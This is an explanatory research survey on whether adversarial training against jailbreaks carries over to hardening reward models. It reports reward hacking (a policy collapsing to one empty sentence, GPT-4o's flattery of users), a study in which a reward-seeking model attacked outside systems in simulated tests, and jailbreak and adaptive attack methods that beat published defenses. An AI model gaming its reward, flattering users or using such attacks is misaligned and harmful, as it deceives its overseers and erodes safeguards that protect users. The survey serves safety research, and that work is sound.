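# Does adversarial training transfer between jailbreak defense and reward-model hardening?

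## Jailbreaks, reward hacking and adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more reliable by finding inputs on which it fails and training it to handle them. Developers of language models use it against jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get output the model was trained to refuse. Reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training, can also be attacked, because the language model can find responses that score well without being good. It is an open question how far adversarial training against one of these attacks also protects against the other.

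If adversarial training does transfer from jailbreak defense to reward models, work on misuse also improves the signal that shapes a model's goals. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to care about that signal. The researchers trained a large Anthropic model on 80 task environments whose scoring they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside computer systems, while the starting checkpoint never did. The study concerns flawed rewards in general, and learned reward models are only one source of them.

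In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that favors a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, that favors the opposite. The second set swapped the preferences. Along an OpenAI training run without safety training, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than early ones did. They distinguish this behavior, which they call reward-seeking, from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a scoring flaw out of narrow habit, without any notion of a grader.

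### Refusals, classifiers and scores

In its simplest form, refusal training means fine-tuning a model to reproduce refusals that developers have paired with harmful requests, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But Xue and colleagues found that models also pick up harmless wording that happens to accompany harmful requests, and then refuse benign questions that share the wording. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack gets the wrong output or score) therefore means little by itself, because a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

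Reinforcement learning can also train an assistant to refuse. Safe RLHF, one of the methods that *RISA* (2026) surveys, trains a reward model on preferences about helpfulness and a separate cost model on preferences about harmlessness, then maximizes helpfulness under a safety constraint. The assistant's refusals therefore depend on how these two models score its answers.

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a deployed two-stage system in which a lightweight probe monitors the assistant's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation required. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds that the classifiers now evaluate each response in the context of the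 whole conversation, because attackers could exploit the previous generation, which evaluated outputs in isolation.

A reward model also reads text and returns a number, but the number stands for quality. Its training data are comparisons: for one prompt, a person or another model picks the better of two responses. For a single comparison, the loss in its usual form, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) give in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, is

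−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, R the reward model's score, log the natural logarithm, and σ the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the average of this loss small. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points it falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points it rises to 2.13.

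The loss in this formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses unlike any in the comparisons. The reward model still scores those responses, but nobody has checked those scores.

A judge does similar work without special training. It is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses, and developers use judges both for evaluation and as a source of reward. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, for example, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of answers, showing it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference based on position.

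The language model in training is the policy. Reinforcement learning changes it so as to maximize

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy, π₀ the model it started from, x a prompt from the training set, y the policy's response to x, and E the average over such prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

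Developers can also optimize without changing any weights by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional figure for its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Both procedures count as policy optimization, and both can exploit errors in the reward model.

### Reward hacking and the gold reward

In reward hacking, the reward score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small policy on problems from a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, with rewards from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Within 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and the share of correct answers fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to writing only one sentence, a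 statement that it would now solve the problem step by step. This particular reward model checks for the first wrong step, and a response with no mathematical claims has none.

Production cases are usually less stark. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and mentions of goblins then increased in responses without that personality as well.

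*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general cause of reward hacking as the policy drifting away from the kind of response on which the reward model is reliable. Researchers have tried averaging over several reward models, changing how they train the reward model as the policy drifts, and using adversarial methods.

The mathematics case was easy to spot because the problems have answer keys. Most requests to an assistant don't, and collecting fresh human ratings throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, defined which responses were better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,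 on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

The proxy's score keeps climbing. The gold reward climbs with it for a while and then turns down, and the gap between the two shows how far the policy is exploiting the proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward under best-of-n sampling with

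gold reward = d (α − β′ d)

where α and β′ are constants that depend on the proxy (β′ has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty). The curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β′), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the fit has log d in place of the d inside the bracket.

In their setup, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how much a policy can exploit a weak reward model but does not fix the weakness.

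More comparison data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived, and then confirmed by experiment, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the maximum divergence allowed for the policy. Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and over that 500-fold increase √(log M) grows by only about 40%. The same law implies that the divergence limit should grow no faster than log M.

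Aouad and colleagues assume, however, that the comparisons are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Adversarial training collects comparisons adaptively, focusing on cases where the reward model is already wrong, so it might do better than the slow curve.

The gold reward also comes from a model, so it has errors of its own. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate a certain kind of bad response, the results will show an improvement even when the policy produces more of those responses.

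### Adversarial training

In its standard form adversarial training is a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L( θ, a(z) ) ]

θ stands for the weights of the model under defense, z for a training example, A for the set of changes an attacker may make to it, a(z) for the changed example, and L for the loss, which is high when the model gets the example wrong. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. For a chat model, z might be a harmful request, A the ways of rewording it, and L the loss for failing to refuse. For a reward model, z is a prompt with its two responses, and L can be the pairwise loss from above.

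Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text, because there are too many possible changes. Developers instead run a search and use the worst example it finds, so the guarantee covers only that search at that level of effort. Tamber and colleagues point out that a small search budget makes a model look more robust than it is.

In each round of adversarial training for a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues search for responses that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average but a second reward model scores very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that a response is both unusual and bad. Without human annotation, they pair each suspicious response, labeled as rejected, with an ordinary response of decent score, labeled as chosen. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch with the same pairwise loss. They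 then attack the new model, because fixing some failures may leave others unfixed, and stop when the search finds no more failures. They acknowledge that a failure that fools both reward models never enters the data, which is the risk of labeling responses this way.

Adversarial training against jailbreaks uses the same loop, with a refusal as the label. The search half is called automated red-teaming when a model or an algorithm does it.

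The searches themselves differ a good deal, and the differences matter for what a defense can promise.

Perturbing embeddings is the most direct method. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with access to the weights can shift those numbers in whatever direction increases the loss. Tamber and colleagues start from a small random shift, take one step in the direction that increases the loss while staying within a fixed radius, and train on the clean and shifted versions together. This takes little enough compute to do on every batch. But the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any actual text, and neither a user nor a policy can send them, so training on them helps only to the extent that the resistance carries over to real sentences.

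In token-editing attacks, the attacker repeatedly swaps, inserts or deletes real tokens and keeps the most effective edits. In the tests of Tamber and colleagues, the search keeps 16 candidates at a time, tries 16 variants of each, and runs for up to 512 steps. Some versions need the model's weights because they use its gradients to propose swaps. Others use random typos or a second language model that suggests plausible words. Tiwari and colleagues combine token editing with continuous optimization, using freely adjustable token choices and a growing penalty that pushes each choice toward a single real token. Token editing often produces text that reads like gibberish.

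Training an attacker model takes the most compute. A language model is trained with reinforcement learning to write whole responses or prompts that make the target fail, as in the round just described. This method requires access to the target's scores but not its weights, and it can find failures that no sequence of small edits would reach.

### Four senses of transfer

Tamber and colleagues argue that researchers study jailbreaks, reward hacking and attacks on search engines in separate silos although many of these attacks share a structure and exploit similar flaws. If that is right, defenses should carry over. "Carry over" can mean at least four things, however:

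- Method transfer: a training method made for one problem works when someone reruns it on the other. For example, Tamber and colleagues took embedding perturbation, which others had already used to defend chat models, and trained reward models with it.
- Data transfer: attack examples from one problem harden a model against the other. For example, a developer adds successful jailbreaks to a reward model's comparisons, with the harmful answers as the rejected responses, and the reward model becomes harder to fool with empty filler.
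- Model transfer: one set of hardened weights resists both kinds of attack without retraining. For example, a chat model with strong jailbreak defenses serves as a judge, and a policy in training has more trouble exploiting it than an undefended version.
- Downstream transfer: hardening the reward model makes the policy that trains on it harder to jailbreak. For example, two policies differ only in the reward model behind them, and the same jailbreaks succeed less often against the one with the hardened reward model.

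Evidence for one of these kinds of transfer is weak evidence for the others. Method transfer requires the fewest assumptions but also saves the least work, since the developer still has to build new attacks and train again. Model transfer would save nearly all of that work. Downstream transfer requires the effect to last through a second training run. The mechanism is clearest when that run includes harmful requests, because the reward model then scores the policy's refusals.

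## How a user attack differs from a policy in training

How much transfer to expect, in any of the four senses, depends on how much the two attackers have in common. They are broadly similar, since a user looking for a jailbreak and an algorithm training a policy to score higher both search for inputs on which a learned function gives the wrong output. But they differ in the text they control, the feedback they get and the strings they are likely to produce.

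### The case for expecting transfer

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check it. FAR AI expects these helpers to be exploitable, because it knows of no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem that has withstood a well-resourced attack. Whether the main system exploits a helper then depends on its ability to do so and on whether training rewards it for doing so. The post rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high-risk, since fooling the reward model is one way to succeed at the training objective. It rates imitation learning, where a model only copies demonstrations, as low-to-medium risk. The post calls these ratings subjective.

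The attacker doesn't have to be sophisticated. The post's main evidence comes from Go, where some of the same researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The adversary won 97% of its games with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to beat an opponent. If the result carries over to language, a policy could exploit a reward model without being more capable than it. FAR AI restated the argument in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), using the example of a "student" model optimized against a "teacher" such as a reward model.

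On this view, jailbreaks and reward hacks are both adversarial examples, and progress on either should teach researchers something about the other. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, has never fully worked in any domain, so a method that reliably stopped jailbreaks would probably rest on a new and fairly general idea. However, that idea might depend on peculiarities of today's chat models. A robust reward model also might not help much if the policy has already learned to pursue something other than the reward, but that doesn't affect whether jailbreak research can produce one.

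Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, turned the analogy into a definition. A reward function R is misspecified at a prompt x if R(x, y′) > R(x, y) even though people judge y to be the better response. To apply this to a chat model whose reward model nobody outside the company can see, they used a known result about the KL-penalized objective. The policy that maximizes it is

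π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. We can therefore treat any fine-tuned model as optimal for some reward function, called its implicit reward, and compute differences in that reward from the model's probabilities.

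Xie and colleagues first tried this on five versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had backdoored, so that each complied with harmful requests when given its own secret suffix. With no suffix, the implicit reward ranked the harmless response above the harmful one about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% with another model's suffix and close to zero with the model's own. They then searched for ordinary jailbreaks by looking for suffixes that shrink the reward gap between a refusal and a harmful answer. When the gap turned negative, the attack almost always succeeded. The probability of one particular harmful answer, which is the usual search target, predicted success much less well.

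This reformulation is neat, but part of the result follows from the definition, because the implicit reward is calculated from the attacked model's own probabilities. If a suffix raises the probability of the harmful answer far enough, relative to the refusal and to the starting model, the implicit reward is automatically wrong. Transfer depends on whether the reward model used in training would make the same mistake on the same prompt, which the experiments don't show.

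Under the definition, both attacks succeed when R(x, y′) > R(x, y) for a worse response y′. A user varies the prompt x, and the model writes the response. In policy training, x comes from a fixed set of prompts and only y varies. So a reward model could rank ordinary responses correctly under every prompt a user might invent and still overrate some strange response to a plain question. Adversarial training that covers only one variable doesn't directly guarantee robustness to changes in the other.

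Some evidence also suggests that flaws spread between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* covers 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong on the first and if the two had similar internal representations of harmless prompts. Transfer increased when the researchers made models more similar by distilling one into another with only harmless data. Attacks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than attacks written in cipher.

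Developers usually build a reward model by putting a new output layer on an existing language model, so it probably inherits many of that model's representations. Natural-language tricks that work on a chat model might therefore also distort a reward model's scores. However, the study is about attacks, not defenses, and it measured harmful responses without looking at scores. If two models share a flaw, attack examples from one are plausible training data for the other, but repairing one model's weights doesn't change the other model.

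### What each attacker has to work with

A user controls the prompt, and often a whole conversation, but has to make the target model produce the harmful text. A policy's response goes straight to the reward model, and the attack needs no further step. The difference is less clear for judges, because a developer pastes the policy's response into the judge's prompt. The response can then interfere with the grading instructions, much as text hidden in a web page can interfere with an assistant that reads it.

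The feedback also differs, and a user attacking a model can have either less access than a policy in training or more. Someone attacking a commercial assistant typically sees only text, either a refusal or an answer. A training algorithm gets a number for every response, and if the scoring is fine-grained, the number can distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can compute gradients through it, whereas standard reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely without computing gradients through the reward model.

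Developers can also suspend users' accounts, limit their attempts or keep a model off the public internet, none of which they can do against a policy. FAR AI's post points out that isolation doesn't work against an internal threat, because a helper has to interact with the system it is training.

It is harder to say whether users or a policy in training can search more. A single user may give up after a dozen attempts, while even a small training run makes thousands. But users copy one another's discoveries and keep searching, whereas each training run begins again from the starting model. Within a run, an update that makes a trick more likely on one question usually makes it more likely on others.

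The last difference is how much harm a failure does. One successful jailbreak can be a disaster if the request is dangerous enough, so developers care about the worst case. A reward model's error does harm in proportion to how often the policy produces the misjudged response, so an error on text that no policy ever writes does no harm. Reward-model robustness therefore seems to be an average-case problem, and an easier one.

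It is only an average-case problem when the optimization is mild. At the optimum, the KL-penalized objective has the value

β · ln E₀[ exp( R(x, y) / β ) ]

where E₀ is the average over the starting model's responses. When β is very large, this is close to the starting model's average reward. As β falls toward zero, it approaches the highest reward that any possible response receives. The penalty works like a dial between the average case and the worst case, and a developer who optimizes hard enough needs nearly the same kind of robustness as one defending against jailbreaks. (This assumes that training actually gets near the optimum, which it often doesn't.)

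### The perplexity gap

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, argue most sharply against transfer. They study judges that answer yes or no to whether a solution is correct, and search for short responses that turn a correct "no" into a "yes". They call jailbreaks "an orthogonal surface" and say that tools for jailbreak robustness would not detect the exploits they find.

Li and colleagues' evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which measures how surprising a string is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that each token is, on average, as likely as one of ten equally likely outcomes. The strings they found by sampling from a judge's own predictions had perplexities between 1 and 100. Strings from a gradient-guided token search, the best-known technique for automated jailbreaks, had perplexities between 10⁶ and 10⁸. A model's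 vocabulary typically has around 100,000 tokens, so the model assigns the second kind of string a lower probability than picking tokens at random would, and a policy seems very unlikely to write one.

But Li and colleagues generated the high-perplexity strings for this comparison by running the gradient-guided search against a judge until it output "yes". Each string was three tokens long and started out as random punctuation. Because the strings were not jailbreaks, the measurement compares two ways of searching for attacks on a judge and doesn't show how those attacks differ from attacks on chat models.

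Actual jailbreaks vary widely in perplexity. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, suffixes from gradient-guided search had perplexities of roughly 91,000 to 114,000. Three methods designed to write readable suffixes produced perplexities between 12 and 374, with most below 100. The readable suffixes from Xie and colleagues' own system also succeeded more often. Against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, they succeeded within ten attempts on 98% of the test requests, compared with 83% for gradient-guided search. Llama 2 resisted both much better, with success rates of 11% and 2%. The two papers used different models to compute perplexity, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a gap of several orders of magnitude between search methods.

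The gap is therefore stronger evidence about one search method than about jailbreaks as a class. It gives good reason not to expect much from training a reward model on gibberish suffixes, but it only weakly supports dismissing jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

Attacks in ordinary prose have a different problem. A passage that sets up a persona may be quite likely in a user's request but very unlikely as a policy's answer to an algebra question. Perplexity as measured by Xie and colleagues doesn't capture this difference, because their readable suffixes are natural as part of a request. For a reward model, the relevant measure is how probable the text is as a response under the policy. Some attacks do occur in both requests and responses. Of the strings that Li and colleagues used to harden one judge, 44% imitated the formatting that marks turns in a chat, which is also a familiar trick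 among users. This overlap is slightly at odds with the word "orthogonal".

### How likely a policy is to adopt an unlikely string

A low starting probability protects a reward model only until the reward is high enough to compensate for it. The formula for the optimal policy shows how high the reward must be.

Suppose the starting model produces a certain exploit with probability p, and the reward model scores the exploit Δ points above everything else. (To keep things simple, let all other responses have the same score.) The exploit's share of the optimal policy's output is then

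p · exp(Δ/β) / ( p · exp(Δ/β) + 1 − p )

The share reaches one half when exp(Δ/β) = (1 − p)/p. For small p, this means

Δ ≈ β · ln(1/p)

A string of n tokens with perplexity P has probability P⁻ⁿ, so ln(1/p) = n · ln P. With ten tokens and β = 0.1, the required advantage is ln P. The last column repeats the calculation with a much weaker penalty, for reasons explained below.

| Perplexity | Starting probability (10 tokens) | Δ needed, β = 0.1 | Δ needed, β = 0.0001 |
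|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 | 0.0023 |
| 10² | 10⁻²⁰ | 4.6 | 0.0046 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 13.8 | 0.0138 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 18.4 | 0.0184 |

With β = 0.1, an exploit's share of the output rises from less than 1% to more than 99% as the exploit goes from half a point below the threshold to half a point above it.

The pairwise loss treats a difference in scores as log odds, so a lead of 2.3 points means the reward model gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the exploit is the better response. Reward models make errors of that size. A lead of 13.8 points means odds of a million to one, which requires the reward model to be wildly overconfident about a bad response. The best version of the argument from perplexity is therefore that, with a moderate KL penalty, an ordinary error is enough for a natural-looking exploit to take over, while a gibberish string needs an extreme error.

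The calculation has several weak points, and most of them make the perplexity gap less informative.

The threshold depends on a string's length as much as on its perplexity. Li and colleagues compared three-token strings from gradient-guided search with their own strings of up to seven tokens. A three-token string at perplexity 10⁶ has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and a seven-token string at perplexity 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are 4.1 and 3.2 points of reward, less than one point apart despite a ten-thousandfold difference in perplexity.

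Many strings can also trigger the same flaw, and then their probabilities add up. If a million different ten-token strings at perplexity 10 all trigger it, their combined starting probability is 10⁻⁴ and the threshold falls from 2.3 points to 0.9. The process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues attacked is an extreme case, since practically any response without a mathematical claim could fool it. For a reward model, the breadth of a flaw may well matter more than how natural any one example looks.

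Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. Li and colleagues scored all the strings with one 7-billion-parameter model, and for each question they kept only the lowest value in each group. The policy in their main training runs was a different, much smaller model. Its most common exploit was an empty response, for which perplexity isn't defined.

Finally, the formula describes the best possible policy, but training works from samples. Each of those runs scored 8,000 responses, and a particular string with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would almost certainly never appear among them. Taken literally, this means training should not have found even the natural-looking exploits. Whether training can find an exploit depends on whether a series of responses leads to it, each likely enough to occur and scoring a bit better than the last. Such a series can end in strange text, and some of the policies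 ended up writing repetitive gibberish that the judge approved. There may also be no such series. With another judge, the policy never found the strings that Li and colleagues already knew would fool that judge.

The last column of the table matters because some experiments use a KL penalty a thousand times weaker than in the example, and the penalty is then barely larger for gibberish than for natural strings. If the policy avoids gibberish in those runs, it is because gibberish is hard to find.

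### Fresh labels as an alternative to robustness

So far we have assumed a fixed reward model, but developers can update it during training by having people compare the policy's latest responses. A commenter on FAR AI's 2023 post argued that this removes most of the need for adversarial robustness. Once the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears among the responses that people label, and the new labels lower its score. In the commenter's view, the reward model therefore only has to be accurate on the kind of text the current policy writes. It will always have errors on other text, but they do no harm until the policy starts writing that text.

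On this account, poor robustness just means that developers need extra labels. The commenter also expected the number of extra labels to keep falling, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

One of the post's authors accepted much of this, and later agreed that the problem in the standard setup is how many labels are needed, but thought the number could be enormous. If the reward model generalizes correctly from each correction, the number might grow linearly. If almost every exploit needs its own correction, it might grow exponentially, and developers might as well have people score the policy directly. The author also noted that deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and saw no reason why the accidental kind that relabeling provides should work better.

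The author also worried that people might not supply labels fast enough to catch a hack before the policy learned it, and that later corrections might teach the policy to hide the behavior instead of removing it. The author suggested returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after collecting labels, then training it again on the updated reward model, so that the final policy has never received reward for the exploit. The scheme also assumes that people can recognize a bad response, which they can't do when the work is too complex for them to judge.

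Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) came close to testing this dispute in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They simulated four rounds of labeling, reward-model training and policy optimization. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, they added preferences over the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

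In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and it turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. This held for reward models trained on all the data so far, on the newest data only or on a fixed-size sample, though using all the data worked best. The improvement came from the new labels. The KL penalty contributed very little, because with β set to 0.0001, a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

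That is good evidence for the commenter's view. A few thousand comparisons of outputs from the current policy prevented the collapse without any special effort to make the reward model robust.

Other results favor the author's reply. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four, whatever design Wolf and colleagues chose. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original checkpoint in every round, which is a stricter version of the precaution the author had suggested. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never got above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the old policy and the new one worked better on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model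 doesn't recover just because it gets a better one. In this experiment, long optimization had left the policy with too little variety in its responses to keep learning, and nothing suggests that it had learned to hide anything.

The experiment used one labeling budget per round and one small policy, so it can't show how the need for labels grows. It also doesn't test the hardest part of the reply, because the gold model defines what counts as good and the labeler therefore can't be fooled.

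Relabeling of this kind is a form of adversarial training in which the policy is the attacker. Its examples come from the text that the reward model has to score correctly, an advantage that jailbreak examples lack. A method borrowed from jailbreak defense would be worth adding if it reduced the number of labels needed per round, removed the overoptimization that remained after four rounds, or worked on responses that people can't judge.

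## How far jailbreak defenses hold against attacks they were not trained on

For a jailbreak defense, facing a new jailbreak on the same chat model is a much smaller change than protecting a reward model, because the model, the task and the kind of attacker all stay the same. A defense that fails against new jailbreaks is unlikely to protect a reward model from exploitation by a policy in training.

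### Where the training attack happens

The most literal approach is to run the adversarial training loop with token attacks, usually suffixes added to a harmful request. Finding these suffixes takes a lot of compute. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the standard gradient-guided search takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to optimize one 20-token suffix, or 256,000 queries for a single training example. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length also protects against quadratically longer ones, so the protection extends beyond the training attacks, but only to other suffixes.

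Continuous adversarial training avoids the search through tokens by perturbing embeddings instead. In the form that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, the attacker looks for the shift δ that maximizes

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)

where x is a harmful request, y a harmful answer, r a refusal, and p the model's probability of giving each. Training then changes the weights to make the same quantity small. A second term penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior on ordinary conversations, much as the KL penalty does for a policy.

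*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on perturbed embeddings also helps against attacks in real text. For a simplified, linear transformer, it derives a bound on the model's error under token attacks that gets tighter as the embedding perturbations in training get larger.

MixAT adds some real token attacks to the embedding perturbations, with a similar running time. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in the model's inner layers, which is meant to simulate the effects of many inputs that nobody thought to try. Circuit Breakers, a related method from 2024, trains the model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, so that a harmful answer turns into a refusal or nonsense.

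### What an unfamiliar attack does

Hu and colleagues compared these defenses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 100 harmful requests. Some attacks added gradient-guided suffixes, some had an attacker model reword the request, and some sent many randomly garbled copies of it. Others used a diffusion language model, which can fill in text at any position, to write natural requests that fit a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "any attack" column also counts plain repetition of the request, and the last column shows how often the model answered harmless questions that look risky.

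| Defense | Gradient-guided suffixes | Reworded requests | Garbled copies | Diffusion-written requests | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Embedding perturbation | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
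| Diffusion-written requests only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Diffusion-written requests plus embedding perturbation | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

Embedding perturbation cut the success rate of garbled copies from 99% to zero, even though the model never saw a suffix or a garbled request in training. But the diffusion-written requests, which are fairly ordinary prose, still succeeded against every earlier defense at least 77% of the time. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they succeeded 92% of the time against embedding perturbation and 75% of the time against MixAT.

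Hu and colleagues explain that adversarial training thoroughly covers inputs close to each training request, but the training set contains few requests, and people can phrase a harmful request in many other ways. They therefore have the diffusion model write the training requests too. Alone, this stops most of the diffusion-written attacks, but garbled copies still succeed 88% of the time. Adding embedding perturbation makes both rates low, so neither method replaces the other.

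The combined method's 32% isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen attack, because the same technique was used to generate both the training requests and the test attacks. Reworded requests are a fairer test. The combined method let through 8% of them, compared with 13% for embedding perturbation alone and 3% for MixAT.

In the same experiments, training on effective attacks protected models better than training on ineffective ones. From 1,000 generated requests per harmful behavior, the researchers trained one model on the 16 that worked best and another on the 16 that worked worst. At equal helpfulness, the first model resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks and the second resisted 39%. Training on a single effective request per behavior raised resistance to 46%, still above the result for 16 ineffective ones. If reward models behave the same way, adding many jailbreaks to their training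 data will do little unless those jailbreaks already fool the reward model.

Most of the defenses also made the model less helpful, lowering the share of harmless questions it answered by about 20 percentage points. Circuit Breakers looks like an exception, but its training data included the test used to measure this. A reward model with the equivalent problem would give low scores to good answers that look odd, and the policy would learn from those scores too.

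### Attackers who adapt

None of the attacks in the table was designed around a particular defense. Before 2025, researchers usually tested defenses with attacks like these, and reported success rates near zero for many defenses. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defenses and got success rates above 90% against most of them. Their attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time, whereas in tests by Hu and colleagues that defense let through 3% of gradient-guided suffixes and 9% of reworded requests. The study by Nasr and colleagues also covered prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant reads on a user's behalf. Against one defense trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% on a fixed test set and 96% with a tuned attack.

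The attack that broke Circuit Breakers used reinforcement learning. A language model with no safety training generated an attack, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. After 32 sessions per request, the algorithm updated the model's weights to favor the attacks that had scored well. This is policy optimization against a hardened model, except that the attacker wrote prompts instead of responses. The attacker was also given the methods section of the defense's paper, which a policy doesn't normally get. The result is still some of the most direct evidence that a defense trained on a fixed set of attacks might fare poorly as a training signal.

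Nasr and colleagues draw on experience with image models, where training on precomputed or weak perturbations also fails and only optimizing the attack inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness. Embedding perturbation, MixAT and latent adversarial training all optimize the attack inside the loop, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test any of them. The diffusion-written requests are the best available evidence of where these methods would fail.

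Automated attacks also miss some weaknesses in these defenses. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 combinations of defense and model. At least one participant succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This gap probably matters less for reward models, where the attacker is an algorithm.

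### Does a larger model generalize its defense better?

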